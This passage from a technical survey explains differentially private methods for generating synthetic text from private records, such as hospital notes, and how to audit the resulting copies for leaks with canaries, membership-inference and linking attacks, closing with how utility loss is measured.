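The note on high blood pressure is certain to do well. A candidate with no votes will outrank the Fabry note 29% of the time, so in a pool with 1,000 such candidates, about 290 would rank above it on average. A common condition can also do badly if its votes are split among many similar notes. If the pool held 40 similar notes on high blood pressure, each would get about ten votes and would be almost as hard to tell from noise as the Fabry note, although some of the 40 would very probably be kept.

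Adding or removing one private note changes one total by 1. Xie and colleagues show that T rounds with noise σ reveal exactly as much as a single round with noise σ/√T, which gives

δ = Φ(√T/(2σ) − εσ/√T) − e^ε · Φ(−√T/(2σ) − εσ/√T)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 10 and δ = 10^-6, one round costs ε = 0.4 and ten rounds cost ε = 1.4. To protect patients instead of single notes, the hospital should give each patient one vote.

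The original image method selected samples at random in proportion to their votes, which produced many duplicates. AUG-PE instead keeps the samples with the most votes and creates more variations. With GPT-2 as the generator and no noise, these changes raised a classifier's accuracy in predicting Yelp star ratings from 44.9% to 67.5%. AUG-PE also needs much less computing than DP-SGD. Producing 100,000 synthetic Yelp reviews with the same version of GPT-2 took 27 to 139 GPU hours with AUG-PE, depending on the number of variations, and 1,771 with DP-SGD.

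### Apple's votes on devices

The private texts can also stay on their owners' devices. Apple announced in April 2025 that it would use a vote of this kind to learn what its customers' emails are typically about. It writes a large set of synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a sample of recent emails and picks the closest one. Differential privacy lets Apple estimate which synthetic messages are picked most often without learning what any one device picked. If the tennis invitation is among them, Apple can add a version about another sport for the next round.

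### Private prediction

Private prediction uses the records at every word. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, divide the private corpus into batches and generate text from each batch as follows:

1. They place each record in its own prompt, with a request to write something similar.
2. The model reads all the prompts in the batch and gives every possible next token a score for each prompt.
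3. They clip the scores to a range from −C to C.
4. They average the clipped scores over the batch and draw one token at random, favouring high averages.
5. They add that token to the end of every prompt and repeat.

If a token has score u and the highest score for that prompt is u_max, the clipped score is

max(−C, u − u_max + C)

The best token gets a score of C, and any token more than 2C below it gets −C. The chance of drawing a token is proportional to e^(average score / t), where t is the temperature.

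Let B be the batch size. Adding or removing one record changes each average by at most C/B, so it changes e^(average score / t) by a factor of at most e^(C/(Bt)). The probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum that ensures this can change by the same factor. A token's probability can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2C/(Bt)), and each token costs at most

ε = 2C/(Bt)

Amin and colleagues got good results with C = 10, B = 250 and t = 2, for which each token costs 0.04. Simple addition would give ε = 4 for 100 tokens. Their more exact accounting uses the same formula as for DP-SGD, but with a different ρ for m tokens:

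ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where ρ = (m/2) · (C/(Bt))²

The table applies this formula with C = 10 and δ = 10^-6.

| Plan | Batch size | Temperature | Tokens per batch | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 250 | 2 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Twice the batch | 500 | 2 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Half the temperature | 250 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Four times the text | 250 | 2 | 400 | 2.2 |
| A tenth of the batch | 25 | 2 | 100 | 12.5 |

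Each record belongs to only one batch, so the same ε covers the text from all the batches together. This requires each record's batch to depend only on the record itself. If a hospital sorted its notes by date and cut the list every 250 notes, removing one note would shift all the later notes.

Averaging hides rare details. Suppose one note in the batch of 250 makes "migalastat" the obvious next word, while the other 249 make it very unlikely. That note can raise the word's odds by a factor of at most 1.04. Eight such notes could raise them by a factor of 1.4, and all 250 by a factor of 22,000.

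Every generated token uses some of the privacy budget, which limits the amount of text. A clinic with 2,553 reports would have ten batches of 250 and could generate about 1,000 tokens at ε = 1.1, enough for five reports of 200 tokens. With all the reports in a single batch, it could generate about 10,000 tokens at the same ε. But the model would then have to process 2,553 prompts for every token, and each synthetic report would blend all of the clinic's reports.

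Some tokens need no private information, such as the second half of a common phrase. Amin and colleagues also run the model on a public prompt and compare its predictions with the private average, adding noise to the comparison. If the two are close, they draw the token from the public predictions, which uses no privacy budget. For film records in a strict computer format, at ε = 1 and a temperature of 2, this increased the number of generated records from 94 to 893 and the share with valid formatting from 81% to 96%. A higher temperature uses less privacy budget, but it makes the model choose more of its words badly. At a temperature of 2.5, 79% of the records had valid formatting with the public tokens, and only 5% did without them.

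Earlier private prediction methods had produced fewer than ten examples at a reasonable ε. Amin and colleagues produced between 2,500 and 200,000, enough to train small classifiers, although the best DP-SGD generators still led to better classifiers. When the private corpus had only 1,024 news stories, private prediction produced more useful examples than DP-SGD. It can produce a small amount of decent text from a small corpus, whereas DP-SGD has to train the whole generator on noisy gradients before generating any text.

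Random batches preserve only what most records have in common. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) therefore groups documents by subject before applying private prediction. Small groups still produced almost random tokens, so a language model must then filter out the useless texts. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, gives the method's reported budget as ε = 10 with δ = 10^-3 per document. By the chaining argument for patients with several notes, δ would be 22 for a patient with two documents, which provides no privacy guarantee.

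### InvisibleInk

Private prediction spends much of its budget on hiding information that was never private. After "The patient was discharged", any model will give "home" a high score, whatever the notes contain. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, clip only the difference that a private record makes. If p is a token's score without any private record and uᵢ is its score with record i, the combined score is

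p + (1/B) · Σ clip(uᵢ − p), with each difference limited to between −C and C

On hospital discharge summaries, these differences were about a tenth as spread out as the scores. A limit of about 1 left more than 95% of them unchanged, whereas Amin and colleagues' clipping needed a limit of about 8. The privacy loss has the same form as before, ρ = (m/2) · (C/(Bt))², so a limit one-eighth as large allows a batch one-eighth as large at the same ε. A synthetic note of 500 tokens at ε = 1 and a temperature of 1 requires a batch of about 120 notes if C is 1, but about 1,200 if C is 10 and every token adds to the privacy loss.

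The saving is mainly in computing, since the model has to process every record in the batch for each token. At ε = 10, InvisibleInk reached MAUVE scores of 0.71 to 0.74 on the discharge summaries with 8 to 16 model runs per token, while Amin and colleagues' method needed 64 to 128 runs to reach 0.70 to 0.72. Smaller batches also produce more synthetic texts from a small corpus. Vinod and colleagues' legal corpus had 1,013 court cases, enough for about 140 synthetic texts with batches of seven but only about eight with batches of 127.

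InvisibleInk also samples each token from a short list, because sampling from the whole vocabulary occasionally produces an absurd word. The list contains roughly 100 tokens that the model rates most likely without the private records, plus about ten that are nearly as likely. Making the list uses no privacy budget because it doesn't depend on the records.

### Steering with a dataset vector

While a language model reads or writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVec*, use the private records once, to find how these numbers differ between real texts and the model's own imitations. For each label, such as a hospital department, the method works as follows:

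1. The model writes as many imitation texts as there are private ones, and EPSVec pairs them up.
2. EPSVec runs both texts in each pair through the model, averages each layer's numbers over all the tokens, and subtracts the imitation's average from the real text's.
3. It clips each difference to a maximum length C, averages the differences over all n pairs, and adds noise.
4. It scales the result to length 1. This is the dataset vector.
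5. When the model generates new text, EPSVec adds a multiple of the vector to the layer's numbers at every token.

Because both texts in a pair have the same label, the subtraction leaves mostly the differences between real notes and model-written ones, such as their abbreviations, typical order and mix of topics. The hospital can then generate as much text as it likes without further privacy loss, and as quickly as with an ordinary prompt.

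The noise added to each number has a standard deviation of

σ = (2C/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For a layer with 4,096 numbers, with C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the noise for 2,553 reports has a total length of about 0.27, while the average difference has a length of at most 1. For a clinic with 300 reports, the noise has a length of about 2.3, so the vector would be mostly noise. The formula covers only one layer, and in the simplest accounting, steering ten layers multiplies the privacy loss by ten.

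EPSVec uses part of its privacy budget on a vote like the one in Private Evolution to select a few synthetic texts as examples for every prompt. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend base models, which need these examples because they have not been trained to follow instructions and tend to drift off task. Instruction-tuned models wrote film reviews that opened in the same few ways. A classifier trained on real reviews could tell the positive generated reviews from the negative ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the generated reviews lacked the mixed feelings of real ones.

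Across four collections, EPSVec's MAUVE scores averaged 150% higher than those of the next-best method, a later version of private prediction. Classifiers trained on EPSVec's text were about as accurate as those trained on real data. A single direction per layer can probably capture a hospital's style, but it has little capacity to encode thousands of separate medical facts.

### Synthesis from noisy sums of embeddings

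Private Evolution is awkward when the texts are on millions of devices, because every device has to download thousands of candidates and vote again in every round. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, describe a method, Fre-E2T, that needs each device at most twice:

1. Each device computes the embedding of its text, reduces it to 20 numbers with a random projection that all devices share, and finds which cell of a grid those numbers fall into. Similar texts usually share a cell.
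2. Each device reports its cell with a fixed probability, such as 50%, and the method discards cells with too few reports.
3. For each remaining cell, the method adds up the full embeddings of the texts that reported it, adds noise, and divides by their number.
4. A model trained to turn embeddings back into text writes one text for each average.
5. A public model paraphrases these texts to add variety.

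Two servers share the work, and neither sees a text or an embedding as long as they don't collude. Bao and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they simulated the protocol on one machine.

In their experiments, a cell needed enough reports to indicate about 100 similar texts, or 50 reports at a 50% rate. If the 400 notes on high blood pressure share a cell, they will produce about 200 reports and pass. The eight notes on Fabry disease cannot reach 50 on their own, so they will not appear unless they share a cell with other notes. Bao and colleagues see this threshold as extra protection, because differential privacy alone doesn't stop a method from writing something close to one person's unusual text by chance. At ε = 4, the chance that an unusual text had a close match in the synthetic copy was about one in 100,000 or lower.

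Fre-E2T's texts resembled the real ones more closely than AUG-PE's did on two of four collections, and about equally on the other two. But at ε = 4, a classifier trained on Fre-E2T's texts predicted Yelp star ratings with 30% to 35% accuracy, compared with 49% when trained on AUG-PE's texts, 63% when trained on real reviews and 20% for guessing. Each collection had around a million texts, so Fre-E2T is better suited to large consumer services than to a single clinic.

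### Guided Diffusion

Turning an embedding back into a convincing text is hard for a model that writes from left to right, because it cannot revise the beginning once it sees where the text is going. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks, fills them all in, erases the words it is least sure of, and tries again. Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, use these repeated attempts to move the text towards a private target:

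1. They compute the embeddings of the private records and use an existing differentially private program to group them into 100 clusters, separately for each label.
2. The program returns a noisy average embedding for each cluster, which becomes a target.
3. At each step, the diffusion model's predictions yield 640 ways of filling in the blanks. The method keeps 32 that are likely and varied, then picks the one whose embedding is closest to the target.
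4. It erases some of the words again. Half are those that contribute least to the match with the target, and half are those the model considers least likely.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no blanks remain.

Only the first two steps use private records, so extra texts cost no privacy budget.

The main test used reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reviews appeared after all the tested models were released, so none could have memorised them. Each method generated 2,000 synthetic reviews at ε = 1 with one of two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B or Dream-7B. Pang and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which of five scores a reviewer gave. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on real reviews, measured by macro-F1, which gives the five scores equal weight.

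| Method | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private Evolution | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| DP-SGD with LoRA | 20.1% | 29.2% |
| Guided Diffusion | 24.9% | 28.7% |

Guided Diffusion clearly beat Private Evolution, whose result is hardly useful. If the scores were distributed as in the 2023 reviews that Xie and colleagues collected, always guessing the most common score would give about 10%. The comparison between Guided Diffusion and DP-SGD is less clear, because repeated runs of each method varied by two to four points.

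Pang and colleagues give no score for a classifier trained on the real 2026 reviews. For the 2023 reviews, a classifier trained on the real text was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 39.9% for one trained on text that Guided Diffusion generated without privacy noise.

On PubMed abstracts at ε = 1, a small model trained on text that Guided Diffusion generated with LLaDA-8B predicted 32.7% of next words correctly. Xie and colleagues report that the same small model reached 34.6% when trained on only 2,000 real abstracts and 47.6% when trained on all 75,316. Guided Diffusion therefore came close to matching an equal number of real abstracts but fell far short of the full private corpus. Pang and colleagues call 34.6% an upper bound, although training on more real abstracts gave a higher score.

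Private Evolution may also have been at a disadvantage with the diffusion models. It scored 22.2% on PubMed with LLaDA-8B, whereas Xie and colleagues obtained 32.4% with GPT-3.5 at the same ε and the same number of synthetic abstracts.

### Access, computing and corpus size

| Method | Access to the model | Main computing cost | Private records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private Evolution | Prompts only | Several rounds of writing and comparing candidates | Enough similar ones to outvote the noise |
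| Private prediction | Scores for all next tokens | Hundreds of model runs per token | Hundreds per batch |
| InvisibleInk | Scores for all next tokens | About an eighth of private prediction's | Tens per batch at ε = 10, over 100 at ε = 1 |
| EPSVec | Numbers inside the layers | One pass through the records, then ordinary generation | Probably a few thousand per label for strict privacy |
| Fre-E2T | An embedding model and a model that reverses it | One pass, then one text per cell | About 100 similar ones per cell |
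| Guided Diffusion | A diffusion model's token probabilities | 448 model runs per text, plus scoring | Enough to fill 100 clusters per label |

Only Private Evolution works with a commercial model that only accepts prompts and returns text. The others need an open model on the hospital's own machines, or at least a supplier that reveals the model's internal scores. Private prediction and InvisibleInk also include the notes in their prompts, so running the model elsewhere would mean sending the notes outside the hospital.

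Guided Diffusion is slow, taking 2.7 hours on eight modern GPUs to generate 2,000 reviews. Private Evolution took 12.2 hours for four rounds with the same diffusion model, but Pang and colleagues did not time it with an ordinary language model, which might be much faster.

### How much the public model already knows

Private Evolution can select only from what the public model writes. With GPT-2-Large as the generator on PubMed at ε = 1, it scored 27.2%, while DP-SGD training of the same generator gave 31.1%. Replacing GPT-2-Large with GPT-3.5 raised Private Evolution's score to 32.4%, but most of the gain came from GPT-3.5's existing knowledge of medicine. Its first drafts, written before any voting, already gave 31.9%, and ten rounds of voting without noise raised this only to 32.7%. Voting in Wang and colleagues' simulated hospitals had the same limit.

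A larger privacy budget helps little. Pang and colleagues conclude that Private Evolution is limited mainly by its supply of candidates rather than by the noise. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because the votes show how many private texts are near a candidate but not how to change the candidate to bring it closer to them. An average embedding does provide a direction, but a rare condition hardly affects it. In an average of 750 abstracts, eight about that condition contribute about 1%.

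Private prediction shows the records to the model, so it can use a word the model would never have suggested otherwise, if most of the batch supports it. InvisibleInk gives up much of this ability in return for its savings. With C = 1 and a temperature of 1, the notes can raise the odds of one word against another at most 7.4-fold, even if every note in the batch strongly favours that word. A drug name too unlikely to make the public short list cannot appear at all.

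When the privacy budget or the batch is very small, InvisibleInk writes what the public model would have written without the private notes. The text is still fluent, so a reader might not notice that the notes contributed almost nothing. On the discharge summaries, the best text written without any private notes had a MAUVE score of 0.69. InvisibleInk also scored 0.69 at ε = 1 with batches of 31 notes, and 0.75 at ε = 10. A hospital should therefore compare any synthetic copy with text that the same model writes without the private records, or it may attribute to those records what the model could produce without them.

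## Testing a synthetic copy for leaks

A hospital can attack its own synthetic copy before publishing it. Each test finds some kinds of leak and misses others, so a result means little without a description of the attacker and the records at risk. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, found that machine-learning papers often use synthetic data in sensitive settings without describing either. They argue that privacy claims should be specific enough to test.

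### Searching for copied text

The easiest test is to search the copy for long passages that also appear in the private corpus. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" will produce many harmless matches. The hospital can filter these out by ignoring any passage with a high support count. The remaining matches need attention because, as the review *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025) points out, longer exact copies make it easier to identify a patient.

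A search that finds no copied text proves little, because a paraphrase can describe a recognisable person without sharing any long phrase with the original note. Generators also leave traces too faint for any reader to notice. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted 50-word test passages, called canaries, in a generator's training data and looked for them in its output. On average, only 0.1 of a canary's eight-word sequences appeared there, the same as for canaries they had not planted. A statistical attack could still often distinguish the planted canaries from the others. For the canary it identified most confidently, the longest passage shared with the output was 52 of 296 characters.

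### Measuring distance

A nearest-neighbour test compares meaning instead of wording. The hospital computes an embedding of every note and measures the distance from each synthetic note to the closest real one in the corpus. It then does the same for real notes that the generator never saw. If the synthetic notes are closer to the corpus than the unseen notes are, the generator has probably copied from it.

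*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes such a test on synthetic hospital notes. On average, the synthetic notes were further from the training notes than unseen real notes were, and the version without differential privacy came closest to the unseen notes. The paper describes the test as preliminary, with canaries planned next.

Distance alone is weak evidence of safety, since synthetic notes may be far from real ones because they are badly written. A fairer test would compare the synthetic notes' distance to the model's training notes with their distance to an equal number of real notes it was not trained on, since poor style affects both. Staff should also read the closest pairs, because one synthetic note about the schoolteacher would hardly change the average distance in a copy of 100,000 notes.

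Distance also performed poorly as an attack. Given one planted and one unplanted canary, Meeus and colleagues could pick the planted one 51% to 59% of the time by comparing embeddings, compared with 50% by guessing. Counting pairs of neighbouring words in the same synthetic text raised this to 62% to 74%. For tabular data, *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) also cites evidence that similarity measures miss privacy risks.

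### Canaries for synthetic text

Canaries let a hospital run a controlled experiment. Meeus and colleagues wrote 1,000 canaries for each test and gave each a 50% chance of being planted in the training data. Those left out showed what scores a record can get by coincidence. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, without privacy noise on either 43,296 film-review excerpts or 120,000 news articles, then generated an equal number of synthetic texts. These were realistic enough to be useful. Without canaries, a classifier trained on synthetic reviews was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

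Auditors usually make canaries as strange as possible, because a model cannot predict strange text from general patterns and has to memorise it. Anyone with access to the model can then check whether it predicts the canary suspiciously well. Someone with only the synthetic copy cannot run this check, because they see only what the generator writes when asked for an ordinary review, and that almost never includes a string of random words. As the canaries became stranger, detection from the model kept improving, while detection from the text rose at first and then fell towards chance.

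Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary opening with a strange ending:

1. They took a real record that was not in the training data and kept its first words, for example the first 30.
2. The original model continued it at a high temperature, which produces unlikely words.
3. They kept the result only if its perplexity was within 10% of a chosen target.

A canary's opening makes the generator more likely to begin a similar text, and its ending gives the generator something to memorise. One canary began with a review of a romantic comedy and continued with a photo agency's caption, repeated twice.

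A hospital shouldn't use a real patient's words for the opening, because the generator may reproduce them. It could instead invent a 52-year-old woman who takes ramipril for high blood pressure, then add that she keeps eleven tortoises and that her brother repairs organ pipes in Tromsø.

To look for traces of a canary, Meeus and colleagues fitted a very simple language model to the synthetic copy. It estimates the chance that word w follows word v as

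P(w after v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of v + V)

where V is the number of different words in the copy. Multiplying these chances along the canary gives its raw score. A raw score is misleading by itself, because some canaries contain common word pairs and would score well anyway. Meeus and colleagues therefore divided it by the average score from four reference copies. They made these with similar generators, two trained with the canary and two without it.

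Suppose "organ" appears 40 times in both the hospital's copy and a reference copy, and each contains 30,000 different words. If "pipes" follows it three times in the hospital's copy and never in the reference, the estimated probabilities of "pipes" after "organ" are 4/30,040 and 1/30,040. That pair alone makes the canary's score four times as high. An attack can combine many such small differences without finding a copied sentence.

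### Access to the text and access to the model

The table shows how well the attack worked on canaries planted 12 times. "Ranking" is the chance that a planted canary scores higher than one held back. "Found" is the share of planted canaries detected when the attack wrongly flags 1% of those held back.

| Canaries | Ranking, model | Ranking, text | Found, model | Found, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
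| Ordinary film reviews | 91% | 74% | 15% | 10% |
| Strange text among film reviews | 99.9% | 62% | 97% | 4% |
| Ordinary news | 99% | 68% | 94% | 5% |
| Strange text among news | 99.6% | 65% | 96% | 5% |

A canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model. Publishing only the text therefore removes much of the risk from attacks that try to detect training records.

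The improved canaries helped on only one of two measures. In tests with 16 copies, giving strange canaries an ordinary opening raised the ranking score from 67% to 76% for reviews and from 69% to 72% for news. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 8.1% to 6.9% for reviews and from 8.9% to 6.9% for news. These drops may be due to chance, because 1% of the roughly 500 canaries held back is only about five.

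Testing only the model can miss leaks in the synthetic text. An attacker with the model can in principle do everything a reader of the text can, since they can generate the text themselves, but the particular attacks differed enough that their scores for the same canaries had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.23. Some canaries that looked safe in the model test were among the most exposed in the text.

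Releasing more synthetic text also made the word-pair attack stronger, so without a formal privacy guarantee, every extra batch gives an attacker more evidence. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports strong membership inference from synthetic text alone, and significant reconstruction of training examples.

### Clinical notes made from key phrases

Film reviews are a poor substitute for hospital records, which are longer and contain many unusual combinations of details. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large American collection with identifiers already removed. They extracted key phrases from each real note, put them in their original order and asked GPT-3.5 to write a patient description containing them. They then trained a classifier on 4,033 notes to assign the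 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes.

In their attack, the attacker ran a patient's real note through this classifier and looked at the 50 probabilities it produced. A classifier tends to be more confident about notes it has learned from, directly or through a synthetic version. "Attacker advantage" in the table is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing gives zero. Coding accuracy is micro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5.

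| Notes used for training | Coding accuracy on real notes | Attacker advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 key phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic, 500 key phrases | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Synthetic, 250 key phrases | 0.66 | 0.32–0.34 |

The synthetic notes were almost as useful and as revealing as the real ones. This is unsurprising because the method copies each patient's most distinctive phrases in order. The attack was also demanding, because it had to be trained on notes whose membership was already known. It did not test what someone could learn by reading the synthetic notes.

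Sarkar and colleagues tested an old model and one form of rewriting, so their result does not show that useful notes must leak this much. In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 comparison of rewriting methods, privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 protected most canaries with little loss of capability, but they used simulated patients and a different attack. None of the studies cited here repeats Sarkar and colleagues' exact test with a current rewriter on real discharge summaries.

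### Linking with outside knowledge

A neighbour who already knows that a patient's record is in the corpus will probably want to learn the rest of the record. Xin and colleagues designed the two-stage attack in *A False Sense of Privacy* for this case.

In the first stage, linking, a language model splits every record into single-fact claims. For each of the attacker's three paraphrased facts, a search program finds the most similar claim in the released text. The attacker's guess is the released record with the most matches.

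In the second stage, claim matching, a language model compares the guessed record with the original and judges whether each original claim is fully supported, partly supported or absent. Three of the researchers judged 580 claims by hand, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at above 0.9. A standard measure of shared wording matched the researchers' ratings less closely.

Xin and colleagues applied the attack to patient descriptions from medical licensing questions and to real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

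| Released text | Information recovered, medical | Information recovered, chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 85% | 85% |
| Commercial identifier removal | 74% | 74% |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing by a language model | 67% | 62% |
| Repeated anonymisation by a language model | 47% | 54% |
| Synthetic, no formal privacy | 48% | 17% |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 8% | 12% |

The top and bottom rows provide a scale for reading the others. The originals score below 100% partly because the search sometimes finds the wrong record. The medical text at ε = 3 still scores 8%, probably because unrelated patients share some facts. On that scale, removing identifiers achieved little, and the ordinary synthetic medical text was about halfway between no protection and the best result.

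The result in the bottom row partly reflects bad writing. Coherence fell from 3.48 to 2.04, on a scale where 1 means very poor, and one patient was described as being in good health with no abnormalities but also as having tenderness throughout the back and limbs. Raising ε to 1,024 barely changed the recovered share of the medical text. Models answering the medical questions did slightly worse with these descriptions than with no patient information.

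Differences in prompting explain the gap between 48% and 17% for synthetic text. For the medical data, the generator received the exam question and its answer as a prompt, while for the chats it generated text freely. A detailed control code taken from a real record can carry that record's information into the copy, even if the generator has memorised nothing.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker already knows. After repeated anonymisation, the search found the right medical record 39% of the time from the first three claims, which usually gave age, sex and main complaint. It succeeded 64% of the time from the last three, which were often details such as laboratory results. Anonymisation had evidently focused on the obvious details. A hospital should therefore test for leaks using several kinds of outside knowledge.

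The data holder should also run the attack on patients whose notes it left out of the corpus. If the attacker recovers 20% of the facts about these patients and 21% of the facts about patients who were included, nearly all of the apparent leak comes from general medical knowledge. The European regulators' John Smith test makes the same comparison.

### Auditing a formal guarantee

In *SYNBENCH*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested generators described as differentially private on nine collections of medical, financial and legal text. They attacked real records that were unusual for their collection, such as the 1% furthest from the rest by embedding, rather than planted canaries. They generated text from 100 versions of a private corpus, each of which included each chosen record with a probability of one half. For scoring, they used word-sequence counts, as Meeus and colleagues had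 done. Their reference models were simple counts from separate records, which need much less computation than extra generators.

They then converted the attack's success into an estimate of ε. Rearranging the bound on membership inference gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

and the same reasoning applied to the attacker's "no" answers gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − false-positive rate − δ) / (1 − true-positive rate))

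The estimate is the larger of the two. If a program correctly guarantees ε = 0.5, the estimate should stay below 0.5, apart from sampling error.

Without privacy noise, one generator's text about financial news gave a ranking score of 82%. With noise, most estimates were well below the claimed ε, but in 5 of 32 settings they exceeded it at some false-positive rate. Nearly all of these cases occurred where the estimate depended on about five records or fewer. The exception was Private Evolution on financial news at ε = 0.5, which exceeded the claim by about 0.1 at a false-positive rate of 89%. Each run had about 50 non-members, so that estimate depends on only five or six correctly identified non-members.

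Sun and colleagues suggest that the generator's earlier training may explain the excess. This is doubtful if the records in the corpus are chosen at random, because the guarantee holds for any starting model, even one already trained on every record, and the test measures only the effect of adding a record. Sampling error or a fault in the program or the test is a more likely explanation. Chance clearly affected the results, because on patients' posts about drug side effects, the ranking score was 39% at ε = 4, worse than guessing, and 58% at the much stricter ε = 0.5.

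*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) also reports separate results for outliers, rare records and ordinary controls.

### Test records that the generator has already read

Earlier training on the same text can also make synthetic data look more useful than it is. If a public model was already trained on a benchmark's "private" corpus, it can imitate that corpus well without learning much from the noisy training. Sun and colleagues found that collections with more overlap with public web text tended to produce more realistic synthetic copies, with a rank correlation of 0.76. About 9.5% of the posts in the collection on drug side effects appeared in the web text, even though researchers need an agreement to obtain that collection.

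Collections differ in many other ways, so Sun and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment using sentences from cancer-research abstracts and OLMo-2, an open model whose training data is public. Each private corpus had 4,000 sentences, and the researchers varied the share already in OLMo-2's training data from 0% to 100%. They trained 303 generators at ε = 4 and measured how well classifiers trained on the generators' output recognised biological features of cancer in real sentences.

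The results are on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is a classifier trained on the real sentences. Reading the whole corpus beforehand raised the score by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the classifier and on how repeated runs were combined. The largest gain was from 39.4% to 42.8%, or about 2.3 points of ordinary micro-F1.

This inflation is small compared with the total loss, since even the contaminated copies recovered less than half of the benefit of real data. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and counted only exact matches, so a larger model or a paraphrased source might give a different figure. For a hospital with unpublished notes, the main problem is that a method that did well on famous public text in other people's tests may do worse on the hospital's notes.

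### Why a test and a guarantee need each other

A leak test gives a lower limit on the risk, while differential privacy gives an upper limit only if the program does what the proof assumes. A program can shuffle notes where the proof assumes random sampling, treat one patient's notes as if they came from different people, or add too little noise, and the synthetic notes will still look normal.

If a test shows with confidence that ε must be at least 1.4, a claim of ε = 1 is false. If the test finds nothing, the claim may be true, or the attack may have been too weak. A copy with no formal guarantee has no proven upper limit on ε, so a test that finds no leak is weaker evidence of privacy for a rewritten copy than for one made with DP-SGD.

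### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital trains a generator with DP-SGD on 100,000 notes and claims ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6 for each note. It plans to publish the synthetic copy but not the generator. The numbers below are invented, but a real audit would use the same calculation.

1. The hospital writes 3,000 canaries with invented openings and strange endings. It sets 1,000 aside for choosing thresholds, plants 1,000 of the others at random and holds back the rest.
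2. It plants each canary only once, because the claim covers one note. A canary with 12 copies could reveal up to ε = 12 without breaking the guarantee.
3. It trains the generator and produces the copy.
4. It gives every canary two scores. The text score divides the canary's word-pair probability in the copy by its probability in text that the public model wrote without the notes. The model score divides the generator's probability for the canary by the original public model's.
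5. For each score, it sets the threshold that 10 of the 1,000 canaries set aside exceed, then counts how many of the others exceed it.

None of these steps compares the output with a real patient's note, so the audit uses no privacy budget. To allow for chance, the hospital calculates a 95% lower limit for ε from the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate.

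| Test | Planted canaries flagged | Held-back canaries flagged | Estimated ε | 95% lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 14 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generator | 90 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

For the generator, the plausible rates are 7.3% and 1.8%, and ln(7.3/1.8) is 1.4. This is greater than 1, so the claim of ε = 1 is false and the hospital does not publish the copy. The copy would have passed if the hospital had run only the text test.

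The hospital's engineers find that the program added only a third of the intended noise. They fix the error and repeat the whole procedure with new canaries. This time the generator test flags 20 planted canaries and 10 that were held back, which gives an estimate of 0.7 and a lower limit of zero. The failed run still counts towards the total privacy loss, because its result influenced what the hospital did next.

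The audit found no evidence that the corrected program breaks its claim, so the hospital may publish the second copy if it considers the combined guarantee strict enough. Disproving ε = 1 would have required flagging about 65 planted canaries, so the audit could have missed a fault too small to produce that many. Short canaries would also fail to reveal a program that clips long notes piece by piece, so some should be as long as the longest real notes. To claim protection for patients instead of single notes, the hospital has to plant invented patients with 20 notes each and run the audit again.

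## Measuring how much utility a specialised corpus loses

Whether a synthetic copy of private records is worth publishing depends on what people can do with it, since even blank pages would pass every leak test. In specialised fields, researchers have usually found large losses in utility, but the size of the loss depends a good deal on how they measure it.

### Testing on real records

In the standard test, researchers train one downstream model on the synthetic copy and another on the real records, then score both on real records set aside beforehand. Retained utility is the first model's score divided by the second's. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, calls this test the most decisive evidence of utility. Some researchers test on synthetic records instead, which can hide a mismatch between the copy and the notes a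 hospital has to process. Others train on the copy plus some real records, which shows whether the copy helps someone who already has real data.

Only the training text should differ between runs. In ContinuousBench, Liu and colleagues train the same starting model on every copy of the corpus with one fixed training recipe.

Most studies report F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of true labels that the model finds):

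F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

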